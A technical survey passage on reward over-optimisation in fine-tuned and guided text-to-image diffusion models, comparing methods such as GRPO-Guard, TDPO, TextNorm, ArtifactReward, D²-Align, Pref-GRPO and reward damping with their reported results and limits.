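GRPO-Guard did better in every case at nearly the same reward, but it also used a lower learning rate than the standard method, which may account for part of the difference. On GenEval with Stable Diffusion, its held-out score still fell by 11%. On the PickScore task, Flow-GRPO's held-out score rose by 16% even though it drew nearly identical faces and distorted bodies, which shows how little held-out rewards can detect. People compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks, and preferred GRPO-Guard's for image quality and overall.

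The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* tests the method with a KL penalty on the text task. Adding the penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed learning substantially. With or without the penalty, GRPO-Guard learned faster than Flow-GRPO and had a higher held-out score. Repaired clipping and a KL penalty can therefore be used together, since clipping limits each update and the penalty limits how far the model moves in total.

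### An earlier diagnosis: one reward for every step

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues offered a different explanation. DDPO gives every denoising step the same reward, the score of the finished image, and they suspected that ignoring the intermediate images encourages over-optimisation. Their method, TDPO, gives each step its own reward:

r_t = r(c, x_0) − V(x_t, c)

V is a critic, a small network that learns to predict the final score from the noisy image, using features from the reward model's encoder. A step's reward is therefore the finished image's score minus the critic's prediction. TDPO also updates the generator after each denoising step, making 100 updates per round of images compared with DDPO's two.

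This probably does not remove the incentive to over-optimise. V depends only on the image before the step, so subtracting it makes the policy gradient less noisy but, leaving clipping aside, does not change its average direction. Training still pushes the generator towards the highest final score. Kim and colleagues later found that TDPO did not prevent over-optimisation of aesthetic scores.

The full method, TDPO-R, also resets part of the critic. Zhang and colleagues suspected that primacy bias, the tendency of a network in reinforcement learning to overfit its early experience, contributed to over-optimisation. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had recommended resetting dormant neurons, whose output is always zero, but in these experiments resetting either the dormant neurons or all neurons made over-optimisation worse. Resetting only the active neurons every ten epochs reduced it.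 Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons keep the critic from overfitting the reward. The experiments support resetting active neurons better than they support this explanation, since a reset disturbs the critic in several ways at once.

The TDPO paper measured over-optimisation by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and plotting a held-out reward against it. At the same training reward, TDPO and TDPO-R had higher held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp produced images in a single painting style, while DDPO put similar grass and sunlight behind its animals, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". TDPO and TDPO-R still produced both paintings and photographs.

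Zhang and colleagues argue against KL penalties using the same kind of plot. They trained TDPO on the aesthetic score with either a KL penalty or resets of the active neurons, and the resets gave better scores on ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore. This is evidence that resets can outperform a particular penalty on one reward, but only weak evidence against KL penalties in general, because their effect depends heavily on the penalty weight, as Passaro and colleagues' runs show.

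Work after TDPO has kept the idea that steps need different treatment. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) also attributes over-optimisation to applying an identical reward at every step, which it says leads to repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) scores the denoised prediction during sampling and trains only on a middle stretch of steps. The stretch begins once the image's content has formed and ends when the score stops improving, to avoid over-optimising the details.

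### Errors close to the pretrained model

All these limits work best against errors on images that the pretrained model rarely produces. They cannot correct a reward that is wrong about ordinary images. When α is large, the average true value under the tilted distribution is approximately

E_{p_pre}[r_true] + Cov(r, r_true)/α

where the covariance is over the pretrained model's images. If it is negative, even the gentlest optimisation makes the images worse.

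The covariance can be positive even when the reward model has a specific error. Suppose the pretrained model shows people from two groups equally often, and the reward model gives one group an extra point for no good reason. At α = 1, the favoured group's share rises from 50% to 73%. The KL divergence of this change is only 0.11, compared with 4.6 for collapsing onto a one-in-a-hundred image. A penalty that easily prevents collapse onto a rare artefact therefore does little to prevent this shift.

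Refinements don't necessarily help with demographic bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS and ImageReward both tend to rank pictures of White people highest, so GARDO would probably not flag this preference if it trained on HPS and used ImageReward as a check. Passaro and colleagues' comparison with the pretrained images would resist a shift towards such pictures, but it would preserve the pretrained model's own biases just as strongly. A larger α reduces the shift, but it also reduces the reward's useful effects in about the same proportion.

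## Building rewards that are harder to exploit

A KL penalty makes it harder for the generator to reach images that a reward model overrates, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. That requires changing the reward itself. The generator may then optimise the new reward just as hard and exploit its remaining errors.

### Calibrating a score against other prompts

*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, ICLR 2024) was an early attempt to make rewards harder to exploit. It first tested how well reward models judge whether an image matches its prompt. Its benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts with 50 images each from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Of these, 150 ask for a specific number of objects, 300 ask for two different objects, and 100 come from existing collections. Three annotators labelled every image good or bad, mainly by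 how well it matched the prompt, and the majority decided. A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores a good image above a bad one for the same prompt, so guessing gives 50%. On the counting prompts, CLIP reached 60%, ImageReward 66% and PickScore 73%.

Their remedy, TextNorm, checks whether the reward model can tell the prompt apart from similar ones. For a prompt c_0 such as "two dogs", a language model or a simple rule supplies alternatives c_1, …, c_m, such as "three dogs" and "three cats". The calibrated reward is

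exp(r(c_0, x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(r(c_j, x)/τ)

where the sum includes c_0 and τ is a constant. If an image scores equally well as "two dogs" and as "three dogs", its calibrated reward is at most one half, however high the original score was. The full method calibrates ImageReward and PickScore separately and averages them, on some prompts with a deduction when they disagree. (GARDO later used disagreement to decide which images to penalise.) On the counting prompts it reached 81%.

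Most of the improvement came from using two reward models. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone scored 76%, calibration raised that to 78%, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82%. With random alternative prompts, the result fell to 64%. The team tuned the method's settings on the benchmark, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

In a human evaluation, generators fine-tuned with TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons for matching the prompt as those fine-tuned with the original rewards. With supervised fine-tuning, image quality stayed about the same. With DDPO, the match improved even more, but the images looked worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the labels used to tune TextNorm were mainly about matching the prompt. Another possible reason is that TextNorm's formula cancels out anything that raises the score equally under every prompt, so the generator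 gains nothing from adding gloss or saturation, or from real improvements in quality.

### A separate reward for artefacts

Calibration can't help with flaws that the reward model doesn't detect, such as the broken limbs and bent rackets that Hong and colleagues found under every reward they tried. For their ArtifactReward, they ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of the answer "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

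The network's weights stay fixed, and an automatic search improves the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model examines some of the images that the network judged wrongly with the current question, diagnoses the errors and rewrites the question. The versions whose answers best match the labels go on to the next round. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

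ArtifactReward preferred the clean image in 80% of the 202 diagnostic pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards. The 80% figure is optimistic if the same images also guided the search. The training results are more informative. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised GPT-4o's realism rating on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 for the small Janus-Pro model and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the large one, well above the pretrained version's 0.55. Adding it to the detector, to the image-text judge, or to HPS and the detector together also raised realism. However, the aesthetics rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small model trained on HPS, probably because the colours became less saturated.

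The loophole seems to have shrunk. However, GPT-4o and Qwen are both vision-language models, so they may miss the same flaws. A generator could also exploit the instruction to disregard artistic styles by learning to paint broken objects in a style that makes them look deliberate, though the higher realism ratings suggest that this didn't happen here.

### Flattening the reward

Methods that follow the reward model's gradient can exploit a further weakness. Tiny changes to an image, too small for a person to see, can completely change a neural network's output, and the gradient shows how to make them. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a CVPR 2026 paper, treat reward hacking as an attack of this kind. They replace the reward with its lowest value among nearby images:

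r̃(x) = min_{‖δ‖<ρ} r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) − ρ·‖∇r(x)‖

An image now scores well only if its close neighbours do too. This removes reward spikes narrower than ρ but leaves broad peaks at almost their full height. In practice, the method moves the image a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and computes the gradient there. To first order, this is the gradient of the expression on the right, so training favours images where the reward is high and not too steep.

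Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights using sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique for making networks generalise better. Before each update, they shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, then compute the update from the shifted position. Neither change requires retraining the reward model, but shifting the weights requires an extra pass through the sampler for each update.

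To test the link between steepness and over-optimisation, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and measured how far the reward dropped within a small neighbourhood of the generated images. Over the course of training, this drop correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. This is only weak evidence that steepness causes the damage, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

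The next table shows the results of adding flattening to AlignProp and to DRTune, a 2024 method that passes the reward gradient through about a tenth of the denoising steps.

| | HPS (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, pretrained | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, pretrained | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
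| DRTune | 32.36 | 22.78 | 1.095 |
| DRTune with flattening | 33.74 | 22.94 | 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, pretrained | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| DRTune with flattening | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

Flattening raised the held-out scores, as a defence against exploitation should. But it also raised HPS, sometimes by a lot. If flattening only stopped the generator from exploiting HPS, HPS should have stayed the same or fallen. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from more stable optimisation, especially for AlignProp, which barely improved on its own reward without flattening. A study with 17 people supports the results, though Kim and Sim consider it too small for firm conclusions.

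Flattening doesn't reliably keep the generator close to the pretrained model. It reduced ReFL's drift, measured by FID, from 76 to 49, but slightly increased DRTune's, from 89 to 93. It also can't remove a broad bias. If a reward model's score rises smoothly with saturation, the neighbours of a saturated image also score highly, so the image's flattened reward is still high.

### Correcting a direction of bias

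Chen and colleagues go after broad biases of this kind. They noticed that HPS v2.1 overrates glossy images, but that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy image's score. HPS v2.1 is the cosine similarity between an image vector and a text vector e, so adding a word amounts to moving e. Their method, directional decoupling (D²-Align), looks for a better move than any single word provides. It learns one vector b for all prompts and scores images against

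ẽ = e₋ + ω·(e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, each rescaled to length one, and ω = 1.5. The method learns b over 3,000 steps with the generator frozen, then fixes b and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

It is less obvious why b should represent a bias. The method chooses b to maximise the corrected score of the frozen generator's images, and it uses no human judgements that could separate a bias from a legitimate preference. When b is small, ẽ is roughly e + 2b (ignoring any part of b along e), so the correction adds a bonus for images whose vectors point along b. The b that maximises this bonus points towards what the pretrained model's images have in common. The correction may therefore partly pull images towards the pretrained model's usual look, which would counteract gloss even if b does not represent it.

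On FLUX.1-dev, D²-Align raised HPS from 0.310 to 0.343, and all four measures of variety in DivGenBench ended at or above the pretrained model's level. Style coverage rose from 0.179 to 0.253. ImageReward and CLIP also improved, but GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.636. Human evaluators preferred D²-Align's images to those of all four other models 48% of the time. The learned vector also worked better than hand-picked words.

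DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which trained for 300 steps, reached higher HPS scores. Some of D²-Align's advantage in variety may therefore come from optimising less. Because b stays fixed, the model could also learn to exploit errors in the corrected score with longer training, and a run of 20 steps can't rule that out.

SRPO (2025) also corrects the reward through the reward model's text input. It scores an image once with words for a desired quality and once with words for an undesired one, then uses the difference as the reward, so a bias that affects both scores equally cancels out. SRPO had a low HPS in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Its ImageReward also fell, from 1.67 to 1.53, and evaluators chose its images for their detail only 16.5% of the time, against 61.7% for D²-Align's. The low HPS may therefore not be a sign of successful correction, even though HPS overrates gloss.

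### Comparing images instead of scoring them

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, which can turn trivial differences into large updates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking. When they trained on UnifiedReward, the score kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. Their alternative uses a model that looks at two images and picks the better one. The reward for image i in a group of G is its win rate,

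w_i = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1)

and GRPO then normalises the win rates as usual.

Taken literally, this doesn't remove the illusory advantage. If the comparisons give four images a clear ranking, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however similar the images are. After normalisation, these give the same advantages as any other four evenly spaced scores, so trivial differences still produce full-sized updates. Any benefit must come from elsewhere. One source may be a more reliable ranking, because Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two images of similar quality directly is more reliable than scoring them separately. Win rates also limit the effect of rare, large scoring errors, which do the most damage. In a group of 24, one wildly overrated image among 23 equal ones gets an advantage of 4.8 under ordinary scoring, whereas the top image gets 1.7 with win rates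 from a clear ranking.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Pref-GRPO improved the overall score on the team's own 600-prompt benchmark by 5.84%, with gains of about 12% on rendering text and on logical reasoning. These results mostly measure how well images follow the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about appearance. Win rates also don't protect against a consistent bias in the comparison model. If the model always picks the darker of two images, the darkest image in every group wins every comparison, and each round of training makes the images darker.

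*RewardDance* (2025) uses a larger reward model, with up to 26 billion parameters. Its reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an image is better than a reference image. According to Kim and Sim, the aim is to stabilise training by increasing the variance of the rewards. But a large reward model with a consistent bias would also give varied rewards. Gao and colleagues' results for text suggest that a larger reward model delays over-optimisation more than it prevents it.

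### Balancing several rewards

Combining rewards makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but someone has to choose their weights. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed set of weights can work, because prompts differ in how high a score a good image can reach. The usual loss is a constant minus the weighted sum of rewards, and they attribute hacking to using the same constant as a target for every prompt. However, the constant has no effect on the gradient. The problem is that training keeps trying to raise the score for a prompt even when the only way left to do so is to exploit an error in the rewards.

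One method sets a reachable target for each prompt. Before training, the pretrained model generates 50 images for the prompt, and several reward models score them. An image is on the Pareto front if no other image scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the front, using optimal transport to pair images with targets so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. At intervals, GPT-4o inspects the generator's images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Once only strong rewards remain, the targets come from the best images in the current batch, so they can exceed the pretrained model's scores.

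The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and four rewards: CLIP, HPS, and two stronger ones called ICT and HP. The new method's images beat the pretrained model's on both ICT and HP for 48% of prompts, compared with 36% for the best alternative, training on HP alone. On all four rewards, the figures were 17% and 14%. Requiring improvement on every reward is a useful test because a large gain on one can't make up for a loss on another.

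Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the pretrained model 76% of the time, to a weighted sum of the four rewards 80% of the time, and to training on HP alone only 61% of the time. Choosing one good reward seems to matter a great deal, perhaps as much as balancing several. The method is still weak on CLIP, where its images beat the pretrained model's for only 44% of prompts.

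### A composite reward at the frontier

The most complete recent example comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard on which people vote between images from two anonymous models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million pairs of votes, covering more than 100 generators. It is a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model with a single added output for the score. During training, they made small random changes to the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, so that the model would depend less on such details.

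This reward was not enough by itself. When they optimised FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, for the preference reward alone, the images grew less faithful to their prompts. Each attempt to fix a problem then revealed another:

- **Presence.** A language model turns each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are keys in the image, and a vision-language model answers them. The reward is the share answered "yes". The generator then began to add things that made the answers more obvious. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.
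- **Absence.** A second checklist penalises anything the prompt doesn't call for. Applied to every prompt, it flattened backgrounds into empty white. The team therefore applied it only to prompts that a classifier labelled as strict, about 31% of them.
- **Known exploits.** The team examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring problems: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photorealism where the prompt specified another style. They added a detector for each. The detector for photorealism compares the image with one that the original model made for the same prompt.

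Each reward is first rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one over the batch. If a detector finds an exploit, a positive preference reward is set to zero, while a negative one stays as it is. An image with garbled text and a preference reward of +1.5 therefore gets 0, and one with −0.5 keeps −0.5. Images get no extra reward for avoiding an exploit, so training doesn't push the generator to optimise the detector's output. The three rewards are then weighted equally.

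The table shows the share of comparisons each version won against the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, according to two AI judges. The team ran everything twice, once with its own preference reward and once with PickScore.

| Reward | Arena reward, Gemini judge | Arena reward, GPT judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 51% | 42% | 46% | 52% |
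| Presence only | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Preference and presence | 59% | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| With absence checks on every prompt | 60% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| With absence checks on strict prompts | 64% | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| With detectors as a fourth reward | 53% | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| With detectors as a veto | 63% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Average of the weights with and without the veto | 66% | 57% | 63% | 62% |

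The 95% intervals extend about 2.5 points either way, and each version had only one training run. Combining preference and presence was better than using either alone, and restricting the absence checks to strict prompts helped in three of the four columns. Rewarding the generator for passing the detectors was clearly harmful, which supports using a veto, although the veto itself brought no overall improvement.

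The veto removed 112 of the model's clear losses to the original but added 142 new ones. The model lost on 204 of the 1,000 prompts without the veto and 234 with it, and only 92 prompts were on both lists. Some of that turnover would occur between any two training runs. The detectors did improve what they were designed to improve, as clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it. Averaging the two models' weights kept some of the strengths of both.

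More votes also raised the win rate, but slowly. It was 54% with a reward model trained on about 10,000 pairs, 61% with about 100,000 or 500,000, and 64% with the full set. This fits the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found for text.

Unlike most work in this area, the study includes a large blind test with people. In live voting on the leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1190 with the preference, presence and absence rewards, and to 1202 with the averaged weights. The total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The last 12 points are within the margin of error, and the team didn't enter the model with the veto alone, so it is unclear from the votes whether people value what the detectors do. The voters also come from the population whose votes trained the reward model. That suits a product for those users, but it makes the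 test easier than one with new people.

Ideogram 4, another generator, gained about 20 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53%. Training damaged the model's ability to render text, so Ban and colleagues added another reward for spelling the requested words correctly.

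## Steering sampling with reward gradients

Guidance steers a frozen generator by adding a correction to each denoising step. One such correction produces exactly the tilted distribution, but it requires too much computation for a real generator. The usual approximation can over-optimise the reward even when the exact correction would not.

### The exact guidance term

A diffusion sampler uses the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), which is the direction in which a noisy image x_t becomes more probable. Here p_t is the distribution of the pretrained model's images after t steps of added noise. The network's output ε_θ approximates −√(1 − a_t) · ∇ log p_t(x_t), so it gives an estimate of the score.

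Sampling from the tilted distribution requires the score of its noisy images instead. Suppose we draw a clean image from p_tar and add noise in the usual way. With q(x_t | x_0) for the density of the noisy image given the clean one, the density of x_t is

∫ q(x_t | x_0) · p_pre(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/α) / Z dx_0 = p_t(x_t) · E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t] / Z

by Bayes' rule. The expectation runs over all the clean images that could have produced x_t. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

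∇ log p_tar,t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]

The pretrained network already provides ∇ log p_t(x_t), so the rest is the exact guidance term. The expectation is called Doob's h-function. Estimating it well requires finishing x_t in many different ways and scoring every result, at each sampling step. *WEIRDO* (2026) instead fits an auxiliary estimator of the correction for each reward while keeping the pretrained network frozen. This reduces the computation needed for sampling, but every new reward needs some training.

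### Scoring the denoised prediction

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a 2022 method for restoring damaged images, avoids the expectation. As *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out, it replaces the whole range of possible clean images with their mean, the denoised prediction x̂_0. For a reward, this means replacing E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t] with exp(r(x̂_0)/α). The logarithm then cancels the exponential, and the sampler uses

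ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − (√(1 − a_t)/α) · ∇_{x_t} r(x̂_0(x_t))

in place of ε_θ. Since x̂_0 depends on x_t through the diffusion network, the gradient has to pass back through that network at every guided step. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out that this takes a lot of time and memory, and that the approximation can become inaccurate when the image is still very noisy.

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, use the same update but choose its strength freely. When they guided Stable Diffusion by CLIP similarity, they used a strength corresponding to α = 0.1. Stronger guidance often made sampling unstable because it moved the image away from realistic ones faster than the denoiser could bring it back. For complex guidance functions, sometimes no strength gave a realistic image that also satisfied the guidance.

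Universal Guidance therefore adds two techniques. Backward guidance takes several gradient steps on the denoised prediction to find a change Δ that improves the score, then subtracts √(a_t/(1 − a_t)) · Δ from the noise estimate. This doesn't require a gradient through the diffusion network. Self-recurrence adds fresh noise after a step to return to the previous noise level, then repeats the step, which gives the denoiser more chances to repair the image. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) groups Universal Guidance with FreeDoM (2023), which uses the same approximation and also repeats steps, under the name "time travel".

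Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD, 2024) changes where the gradient acts. Realistic images fill only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A reward gradient usually points partly along this surface and partly away from it. MPGD applies the gradient to the denoised prediction,

x̂_0 ← x̂_0 + c_t · ∇_{x̂_0} r(x̂_0)

and uses an autoencoder to keep the change along the surface, where c_t is a step size. The sampler then continues from the altered prediction. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) explains that the next noisy image therefore stays close to noisy versions of realistic images. In latent diffusion models, the autoencoder that is already part of the generator can do this job. *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for its own projection: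 if the steps are small enough, the projected update stays closer to the manifold than the ordinary one.

This protects against changes that make the output stop looking like an image. It doesn't limit how far guidance moves the sample along the surface, so a generator could still drift towards the same glossy, centred portrait every time.

### How the approximation pulls too hard

Suppose an image is a single number, the reward is r(x) = −(x − m)²/2, and the clean images that could have produced x_t follow a normal distribution with mean x̂_0 and variance s². The expectation then has a closed form:

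E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t] ∝ exp( −(x̂_0 − m)² / (2(α + s²)) )

The exact pull on x̂_0 is therefore (m − x̂_0)/(α + s²), while the approximation gives (m − x̂_0)/α. With α = 0.1 and s² = 0.9, the approximate pull is ten times as strong as the exact one.

The exact term is weaker because the final image is not yet determined. Some of the possible clean images already lie near m, and only a small push is needed to favour them. The approximation treats the mean as the finished image and pushes all of it towards m. The resulting error vanishes at the end of sampling, when s² reaches zero, and is small whenever α is much larger than s². It is largest early in sampling and under strong optimisation.

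Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, work out what this does to the finished samples. They study a slightly different shortcut, the plug-in estimator, which draws k possible clean images from x_t and follows the gradient of

log( (1/k) · Σ_i exp(r(x_0^(i))/α) )

With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential again. For a quadratic reward and normally distributed data, the average pull then equals the pull from scoring the denoised prediction. The next table applies their formulas to a pretrained distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a reward that peaks at m = 2.

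| α | Mean, tilted distribution | Mean, guided samples | Standard deviation, tilted distribution | Standard deviation, guided samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 0.30 | 0.007 |

At α = 0.1, the guided samples overshoot the best possible value and are almost identical. Their variance shrinks exponentially as 1/α grows, whereas the tilted distribution's variance shrinks only in proportion to α.

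Drawing more clean images helps very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k draws can shift the final samples from the one-draw result by at most a constant times √(log k), so closing a large gap takes exponentially many draws. A weaker constant pull doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, steering with α = 0.42 gives the correct standard deviation for a target of α = 0.1, but the mean is still wrong, at 2.31.

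They conclude that this approximation is enough to cause reward hacking, even without a complicated neural reward or a bias from training. This is true if reward hacking means losing fidelity to the pretrained distribution in pursuit of the reward. But the example would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because its reward contains no error. The approximation makes the sampler optimise the reward more strongly than the chosen α specifies, so any errors in the reward have more influence.

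### Reward damping

The Gaussian example also suggests a remedy, which is to replace 1/α with 1/(α + s²) at each step. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. If the pretrained distribution has variance v in every direction, then a flow model at noise level t has

s² = v·t² / (t² + (1 − t)²·v)

Damping is strongest at t = 1, where the image is pure noise and s² = v, and vanishes at t = 0. Damping needs no extra samples, and in this special case it recovers the exact guidance. (Their version has 2s² instead of s² because it leaves out the factor of ½ in the reward.) Real images don't have a single variance, so in practice v must be tuned.

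They tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters. An auxiliary network, called a Diamond map, supplied the possible clean images. One reward measured how blue the picture was, another the brightness of a circle in the top right corner, and a third was ImageReward. Undamped guidance produced several clear failures:

- it removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle;
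- it turned a painting so blue that the artist or the candles disappeared;
- it raised ImageReward with one dramatic picture of a miner, although the prompt asked for a split scene above and below ground.

The damped images kept these elements while still responding to the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi judged damping at least as good as drawing eight clean images per step. Drawing eight took 37 to 76 seconds per picture, compared with 11 to 23 seconds for drawing one.

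This evidence is suggestive but limited to four images per setting for a handful of prompts, without held-out scores. The experiment also hardly tests the shape of the schedule, because the strength was nearly constant for most of the sampling in most damped runs. Those runs used a nominal strength 1/α of 100 and √v = 0.1, so by the formula the strength starts at 33 and has only reached 37 when the noise level falls to 0.2. The undamped runs used 50 or 100, so much of the improvement may come from weaker steering. One exception is a market scene whose damped strength started at 67, higher than the undamped 50, and the picture still looked more balanced. All of these runs also rescaled the gradient to length one, a common way to keep sampling stable, so the strengths don't correspond directly to an α in the tilted distribution.

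### Choosing between kinds of image

Damping corrects the pull within one mode, but it doesn't help the sampler reach a better one. The exact guidance term can, because it gives each mode a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, so a distant mode with a high enough reward attracts the sample. But the plug-in estimator uses only clean images drawn from x_t, which usually belong to the mode that x_t is already in.

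Dandapanthula and Boffi prove results for an extreme case in which the pretrained model produces two well-separated modes equally often and the reward deducts R points from everything on one side of zero. The tilted distribution puts a share of 1/(1 + exp(−R/α)) on the unpenalised side. Plug-in guidance leaves that share at one half for any finite k and any R, because a step-shaped reward has no gradient except at the jump. Best-of-n raises the share to 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation, it reached 93% with four images and 99.6% with eight.

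The theorem relies on that step. With a smooth reward, guidance did shift samples towards the better mode. Best-of-n sampling also reproduces the tilted distribution only if n is chosen to match α. When R/α = 1, the tilted distribution has 73% of samples in the better mode, but best-of-four sampling puts 94% there.

A test with FLUX shows the same weakness in a more realistic setting. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign, and the reward came from asking a vision-language model whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method, and the expected result of keeping the best of several images.

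| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, one draw | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, eight draws | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Undamped guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe this as reward hacking, but it is failed optimisation rather than over-optimisation. Damped guidance scored higher than no guidance, but the difference is within the margin of error. With 16 images to choose from, guidance made almost no difference.

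### Too much and too little optimisation

Kim and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in 2025. They found that approximate guidance raises the target reward too little, and attributed this to inaccurate predictions early in sampling. Guidance gave low rewards on their mixtures of Gaussian clusters.

The two findings are compatible, because guidance can optimise too hard within a mode while failing to move samples out of a bad one. The samples then crowd around the best images nearby, but the average reward stays low because many of them are in the wrong mode. Dandapanthula and Boffi observed this failure to leave bad modes on a checkerboard-shaped distribution with a single region of high reward. Samples from one-draw guidance were too scattered, with a total variance of 1.93, compared with 0.46 for the tilted distribution.

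The approximation's error also depends on how the reward curves. The approximation overshoots in the example above because the quadratic reward curves downwards. For a linear reward and a normal distribution with fixed variance, the approximate and exact pulls are equal. If the reward curves upwards, as in r(x) = (x − m)²/2, the exact pull is (x̂_0 − m)/(α − s²) as long as s² is below α, and the approximation is too weak. A neural reward model probably has regions of each kind.

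The noise schedule can also weaken guidance. Like DPOK, it can reach the tilted distribution only if the sampler adds enough fresh noise to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Such a sampler is numerically unstable near the start, so in practice people use less noise. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that even exact guidance then moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance. Let ρ be the correlation between the starting noise and the finished image. In one dimension, guidance moves the mean a fraction

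v(1 − ρ²) / (α + v(1 − ρ²))

of the way to m. With v = α = 1, that is half of the way if ρ = 0 but only a third if ρ² = 0.5. This error partly cancels the excessive pull of the plug-in estimator, though no practical schedule makes them cancel exactly.

Strong guidance damaged the images in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and users who avoid it will see smaller gains in reward. A low final reward is therefore poor evidence that a guidance method samples accurately from the tilted distribution.

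### Steepest Guidance

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, start from the difficulty of estimating the exact term with few samples. Its gradient is a ratio,

∇E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t] / E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]

and dividing one noisy estimate by another generally gives a biased result, even if each estimate is right on average. They replace the ratio with the gradient of the expected reward, (1/α)·∇E[r(x_0) | x_t], which is the direction that improves the average reward fastest at that moment.

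This gradient can be estimated without differentiating the reward. For a flow model it equals

(1/α) · (1 − t)/t² · E[ (r(x_0) − r̄)·(x_0 − x̂_0) | x_t ]

where r̄ is the average reward of the possible clean images. The sampler draws four or eight of them, moves towards those that score above the others and away from those that score below. If the draws come from the correct distribution, the estimate is unbiased. It also works for rewards such as JPEG file size.

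Removing the estimation bias doesn't remove the excessive pull. For smooth rewards, the plug-in estimator with one draw follows, on average, exactly the expected-reward gradient, which in the Gaussian example is again (m − x̂_0)/α. Takakura and colleagues prove that their method raises the expected reward, but this reward is the reward model's score, so the guarantee doesn't protect against over-optimisation.

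In a toy experiment with Steepest Guidance, the pretrained distribution had two modes, and a step-shaped reward favoured one of them. The method found the favoured mode, because comparing sampled images reveals the jump in reward even though the reward has no gradient. But the samples did not match the tilted distribution.

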